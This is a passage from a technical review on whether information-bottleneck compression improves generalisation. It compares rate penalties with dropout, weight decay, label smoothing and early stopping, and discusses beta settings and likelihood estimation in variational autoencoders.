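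They also measured this decodable information in 562 trained networks with nearly zero training loss. Its rank correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of four other measures on the same networks.

The decodable bottleneck deals with complicated decoders better than with encoders that memorise. The encoder from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues gives every cat in its training set one code and every dog another, so it satisfies both conditions on that set. The theorem excludes it only because the conditions must hold for the true distribution. A learner has to estimate them from a sample.

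### What remains of the case for compression

Elidan and Friedman argued that a good model has to discard the details of its particular training examples. Discarding them from the hidden variable T alone is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation. It is not sufficient because in the single-cluster model, T holds no information about individual examples, but the decoder stores them all. It is not necessary because ReLU networks can generalise well without a compression phase.

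The argument is stronger for the mixtures that Elidan and Friedman used. Every template in them is a weighted average of the training images, so only the assignments and the prior can make templates differ. When 25 clusters merge into five distinct ones, the decoder has 11,520 separate pixel probabilities instead of 57,600. Compressing the assignments therefore also simplifies the decoder, so in these models I(T;Y) can act as a rough substitute for a limit on the decoder's complexity. This does not hold for a decoder that can store individual images.

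The newer bounds support a broader version of the claim, in which the whole fitted model should depend little on its training set. But a model can generalise without meeting this condition. In Ngampruetikorn and Schwab's regression problem, the ridge estimate with the lowest prediction error carried infinite information about the noise in its training set.

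## Evidence from neural networks: compression against other regularisers

Compression may improve prediction more than other regularisers do, even if it guarantees nothing. Few researchers have tested this for mixture models, but several have for neural networks. Most of these networks predict a label from an input, and researchers usually measure accuracy on new inputs rather than held-out log-likelihood. Variational autoencoders need no labels and provide a test closer to the digit mixtures.

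### A noisy code with a penalty on its rate

Alemi and colleagues put a bottleneck inside a classifier. An encoder network turns each input into a list of means and standard deviations. The code is a random draw from the corresponding Gaussians, and a decoder predicts the label from it. Training minimises the average of

−log P(label|code) + β D(Q(code|input) || P(code))

where P(code) is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Researchers call the divergence the rate. A number with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

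½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

nats to it. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, because it is pure noise. The encoder can lower the rate by moving its means towards zero or by adding noise, and both make inputs harder to tell apart.

Gradient descent cannot pass through a random draw, so the network computes each number as μ + σε, with ε drawn separately from a standard Gaussian. The loss is then a smooth function of μ and σ, and one draw per input gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

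A classifier's likelihood covers only the labels, so maximum likelihood corresponds to β = 0, and any positive β compresses more. In a variational autoencoder, which models the inputs, maximum likelihood corresponds to β = 1.

### The MNIST comparison

In 2016, Alemi and colleagues compared their method with three other regularisers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and the confidence penalty rewards uncertain predictions. The last column gives the error rates that Pereyra and colleagues had reported for these three.

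| Method | Error, Alemi and colleagues | Error, Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.38% | |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | |

The bottleneck made 25 fewer errors than the unregularised network, but only four fewer than Pereyra and colleagues' version of the confidence penalty. The two versions of the confidence penalty differ by 19 errors, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to slightly different training settings. Tuning therefore mattered more here than the choice between the two best methods. The networks may also have differed, because Alemi and colleagues say they used the same architecture throughout but describe one hidden layer in the baseline and two in the bottleneck's encoder. They did not claim to have found the best regulariser, and said that finding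 it would take much more experimentation.

The results also depended on β. When β was very small, the encoder added almost no noise to the code, and the test error was higher than the training error. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code carried fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to distinguish ten classes. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the code carried roughly 10 to 100 bits.

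A rate of 100 bits overstates how much information the code holds about the input. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a code can carry at most log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, about which image it came from. At least 84 of the 100 bits must therefore come from the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the fixed Gaussian. The code may still identify every training image at this rate.

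### The learnability threshold

Too strong a compression penalty can prevent learning altogether. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) trained networks of this kind to tell 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels at random. Their β multiplies the information about the label, so the weight on compression is 1/β. When β was below 3.25, and the compression weight therefore above 0.31, the networks did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply once β was just above 3.25.

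As in the original bottleneck, an empty code, which ignores its input, is always optimal for β up to 1. Label noise raises this threshold because each bit a code keeps about the input then provides less information about the label.

Wu and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees learning. Choose any group G of inputs. The best code is not the empty one if β exceeds

[1/P(G) − 1] / E[P(label|G)/P(label) − 1]

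where the expectation is over the labels in the group. The group that gives the lowest value is the "conspicuous subset". It tends to be large, with consistent labels that are rare elsewhere.

For two equally common digits with 20% of labels flipped, let G be all the true 0s. The numerator is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 and the denominator is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the condition is β > 2.8. The networks needed a slightly higher β, which makes sense because a model with limited capacity is less certain about the labels than the data allow. With 45% of labels flipped, the threshold rises to 100, so the weight on compression would have to be below 0.01. Noisy labels make overfitting more likely, but they also reduce the range of penalties that allow learning.

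The clusters in IB-EM merge below a critical γ for a similar reason. But a trained network can fail at a much lower compression weight than the ideal bottleneck does. With ten equally common classes and no label noise, the formula allows weights up to 1, yet Alemi and colleagues' network started to fail at about 0.01.

### What each regulariser restricts

Weight decay adds (λ/2) Σ wⱼ² to the loss, which penalises large weights but does not measure information. If an encoder's means and noise both shrink tenfold, the code carries the same information, even though the weights that produce the means are ten times smaller.

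Weight decay and the rate penalty are identical in one simple case, where the noise is fixed at σ = 1 and the mean of the code, μ, is a weighted sum of uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The rate is then ½μ², which averages to half the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying it by β gives weight decay on the encoder with λ = β. The two penalties differ once the encoder can adjust the noise.

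Dropout restricts how much the network relies on any one unit. Take a linear predictor trained on squared error with the same kind of inputs. Dropping each input with probability p, and dividing the others by 1 − p, keeps the average prediction the same but adds noise. The expected squared error rises by

[p/(1−p)] Σ wⱼ²

which is again weight decay. In other networks, dropout can work against compression. Suppose a unit outputs −1 or 1 and carries one bit. If dropout sets it to zero half of the time, it carries half a bit on average, but ten copies of the unit together carry 0.999 bits. Dropout therefore encourages copies, while a rate penalty with a fixed Gaussian charges for each one.

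Early stopping restricts how far the weights move from their starting point. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero learns fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most. After k steps of size η, the weight in a direction with variance v has covered 1 − (1−ηv)^k of the distance to its final value. Weight decay keeps v/(v+λ) of it. With ten steps of size 0.1, and with λ = 1, the shares are:

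| Variance of the inputs | Early stopping | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The results are similar, though no single λ matches early stopping in every direction.

These matches hold for linear models. In deeper networks, the main difference is that weight decay, dropout and early stopping can all restrict the decoder, while a rate penalty acts only on the codes. The single-cluster model that memorised its training set had a rate of zero, so no rate penalty could have changed it.

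### Label smoothing as a bottleneck

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty restrict the network's output. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, showed that both are close to the variational bottleneck. Suppose the code is a class drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities, the decoder repeats that class, and P(code) is uniform. Taking the logarithm after averaging over the draws, instead of before, then turns the variational bottleneck into the confidence penalty. Reversing the direction of the divergence then gives label smoothing, apart from constants and the relative weight of the two terms.

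With ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the classes are equally common and the network matches these targets, its output carries 2.6 bits about the input, compared with 3.3 bits without smoothing. With smoothing of 0.5, it carries 0.9 bits.

Kudo proved that these outputs achieve the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of information on the training data, assuming a flexible network and no input that appears with two different labels. But this kind of optimality is easy to achieve. Ordinary maximum likelihood reaches one end of the curve of best possible trade-offs. A code that gives the correct label but sometimes replaces it with a blank is also on the curve, and Kudo expects it to generalise badly.

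Kudo then pasted handwritten digits over small colour photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs. With label smoothing, the last hidden layer held much less information about the digits, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Kudo suggests that the training settings may have hidden a benefit because they suited networks without smoothing. As it stands, the experiment shows that a regulariser can remove irrelevant information from a code without significantly improving prediction.

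### Trials from 2026

Two newer trials report better accuracy from bottleneck penalties. In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the usual rate penalty and a second penalty that measures each code's divergence from a Gaussian centred on a point for its class. The second penalty targets what the code reveals about the input beyond the label. They compared no penalty, each penalty alone and both together, with the same network, data split and training schedule. The table shows accuracy on microscope images of blood cells, averaged over the classes.

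| Training data | No penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 images per class | 45.31% | 48.72% |
| 1% of the images | 63.49% | 72.22% |
| All images | 92.90% | 94.52% |

The gain was largest with 1% of the data, which broadly fits the idea that regularisers help most when data are scarce. Each penalty alone also did better than no penalty. In a separate task, outlining glands in tissue images, using both penalties with four training images raised the overlap score only from 0.537 to 0.548.

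On blood cells, the strongest alternative, centre loss, achieved most of the gain without a bottleneck. It pulls the codes of each class towards their average. With 1% of the data, it was 2.44 points behind the two penalties together and achieved about 72% of their improvement over no penalty. Part of the class penalty is itself a form of centre loss, because it includes the squared distance from each code's mean to the centre of its class. The shared schedule makes the comparison fairer but does not ensure equal tuning. Using both penalties also means setting two strengths instead of one.

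Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a penalty to networks that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. The penalty limits the information that the concepts carry about the image. These are the results for one common type of concept model, with two versions of the penalty:

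| Data set | No penalty | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Animals | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Mixed objects | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The penalties also reduced leakage, which is information in the concepts beyond what they are meant to represent. On the bird data, one leakage score for this model fell from 4.69 to about 2.

Three other results cast doubt on whether compression caused the gain in accuracy. First, the second version's accuracy on birds hardly changed with the strength of the penalty, staying between 72.4% and 72.9% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The sweep did not include β = 0, which would have helped separate the effect of the penalty from that of the random noise the penalised networks add to the concepts. Second, some of the ordinary concept models carried less information about the images than the penalised ones.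 Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features. Third, training the ordinary model for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 raised its accuracy on birds from 70.8% to 79.5%, a far larger gain than the penalty gave. The second version still led after the longer training, with 81.0%.

Galliamov and colleagues also kept the baselines at their original settings while trying several ways of implementing the penalty. One version first scored 60.8% on birds, ten points below the unpenalised model, then reached 72.6% when they blocked part of its gradient. They kept weight decay at 0.001. The trial therefore shows that the penalty can improve an existing training recipe, but not that it works better than a well-tuned conventional regulariser.

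### Measuring likelihood in variational autoencoders

For variational autoencoders, the question is whether a β above 1 (γ below 1) improves the held-out log-likelihood.

Answering it requires a good estimate of that likelihood. Training gives only the variational bound, which is too low when the encoder's assignments are poor. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes the usual remedy, importance sampling, which draws L codes from the encoder and computes

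log P(x) ≈ log [(1/L) Σₗ P(x,tₗ) / Q(tₗ|x)]

For example, suppose the code has two equally likely states, and an image has probability 0.2 under one and 0.02 under the other. The true probability of the image is 0.11, so its log-likelihood is −2.21. If the encoder is undecided between the states, the two ratios are 0.2 and 0.02. The bound averages their logarithms, which gives −2.76. Importance sampling averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, and its estimate approaches −2.21 as the number of samples L grows. Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the code has many dimensions.

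*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that, among the best solutions for each β, the variational bound is highest at β = 1. This is expected because training at β = 1 maximises the bound itself. A different β can give a higher bound only on data outside the training set, or because training stopped short of the optimum.

People often use a large β to obtain codes whose dimensions have separate meanings, and this can lower the likelihood. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) gives estimates based on 5,000 samples for the models with the best codes by this standard:

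| Images | Large β | Log-likelihood at large β | Log-likelihood, ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 4 | −46.1 | −43.3 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 32 | −3,534 | −3,517 |

The comparison shows that better codes can come with worse likelihoods, but it does not identify the best β because each ordinary autoencoder was a single run chosen at random.

The variance assumed by a Gaussian decoder can also change the effective strength of the penalty. If the decoder assumes a pixel variance of s² around its prediction, its fit term is the squared error divided by 2s². Suppose the right variance is 0.01 but the programmer fixes it at 1. The fit term then has a hundredth of its proper weight, so training at β = 1 gives the same reconstructions and codes as training at β = 100 with the right variance. Lowering β to 0.01 merely corrects this mistake. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) therefore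 separates β from the decoder's variance.

### A sweep of 6,000 autoencoders

In the largest test of β and generalisation, *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues trained more than 6,000 autoencoders with 12 values of β from 0.001 to 5. Their main data set had 163,840 computer-generated images of a J-shaped block that varied in position, size, angle and colour. Their decoder treats each pixel value as a probability of being on. This avoids the extra variance setting, but colour values are not really on or off.

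The experiment controlled how closely the test images resembled the training images, with five runs per setting. The table shows which β gave the best estimated log-likelihood on new images.

| Training images | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 82,000, covering all variations densely | near 1 | near 1 |
| 16,000, covering a smaller range just as densely | near 1 | near 1 |
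| 16,000, spread thinly over all variations | near 1 | 0.1 |
| 82,000, with some combinations left out | near 1 | well below 1 |

In the settings where overfitting was worst, the best β was therefore below 1, meaning less compression than maximum likelihood. A β of 0.1 corresponds to γ = 10, which is outside the range of IB-EM. With β at 0.1, the three-layer networks did almost as well as the one-layer networks on the thinly spread images. With larger values of β, the three-layer networks often reconstructed a new image as one of its neighbours in the training set.

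When β was below 1, the estimated information about instance identity reached its maximum, the logarithm of the number of training images. For 16,384 images this is 14 bits, enough to identify each one. The deeper networks generalised best while their codes held all of this information, which is evidence that a good model does not have to discard information about individual training examples.

Bozkurt and colleagues then penalised the two parts of the rate, I(T;Y) and the mismatch with the fixed Gaussian, separately. Penalising only the mismatch gave almost the same trade-off between rate and reconstruction error as penalising the whole rate, while penalising only I(T;Y) gave a very different one. They concluded that the fixed Gaussian mainly caused the effect. Forcing the codes as a whole to match that Gaussian can require a complicated decoder, and the decoder's weights grew as β rose.

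The result is therefore less direct evidence against IB-EM, which has no such mismatch when its cluster weights are free. But it shows that a rate penalty can worsen overfitting if it pushes the codes towards an unsuitable distribution.

The shallow networks behaved more as the compression view predicts. On the thinly spread images, their reconstruction error on new images was lowest at an intermediate β and rose again at smaller values. Early stopping removed this rise, so the error kept falling as β decreased and the rate penalty was not needed for reconstruction here. The networks were small and their codes had only ten dimensions, and Bozkurt and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

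### Overfitting in the encoder

An autoencoder can also overfit in a way that a mixture fitted by IB-EM cannot, because it encodes new images with its trained encoder. If the encoder fits the training images too closely, it gives poor codes for new ones, and the held-out bound falls even if the decoder is good.

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model tested. Zhang (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, also found that the encoder usually accounts for most of the overfitting, and proposed a training objective to correct it. A β that improves the held-out bound may therefore improve only the encoder, which is another reason to estimate the likelihood itself.

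Restricting the encoder can also help the whole model without a stronger rate penalty. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) reports higher test log-likelihoods from this approach on data sets where the decoder tends to overfit. Another option that needs no stronger penalty is to provide more data. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that autoencoders prone to overfitting generalised better when trained on images from a diffusion model, a separate image generator trained in advance.

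### Learning every β in one run

Choosing β by validation normally means training a new network for each value. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by making the network's weights depend on β. Each layer multiplies its units' inputs by factors computed from log β. At every training step the algorithm draws a new β between 0.01 and 10, so a single network learns the whole range.

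In one comparison, this method took 5,040 seconds, while training separate networks for eight values took 38,492 seconds. In the image experiments, it increased the training time and number of parameters of a single network by at most 5%. On test data, it traded off rate against reconstruction error as well as separately trained networks did, and better on some data sets.

Like IB-EM's path from γ = 0, this gives a range of models from one run. Bae and colleagues used their method to plot the rate and the reconstruction error, not to find the β with the best held-out likelihood. But when the reconstruction error is a negative log-probability, adding the rate to it gives the negative of the ordinary variational bound. An analyst could therefore compare the bound at every β on validation data, then use importance sampling to check the best candidates.
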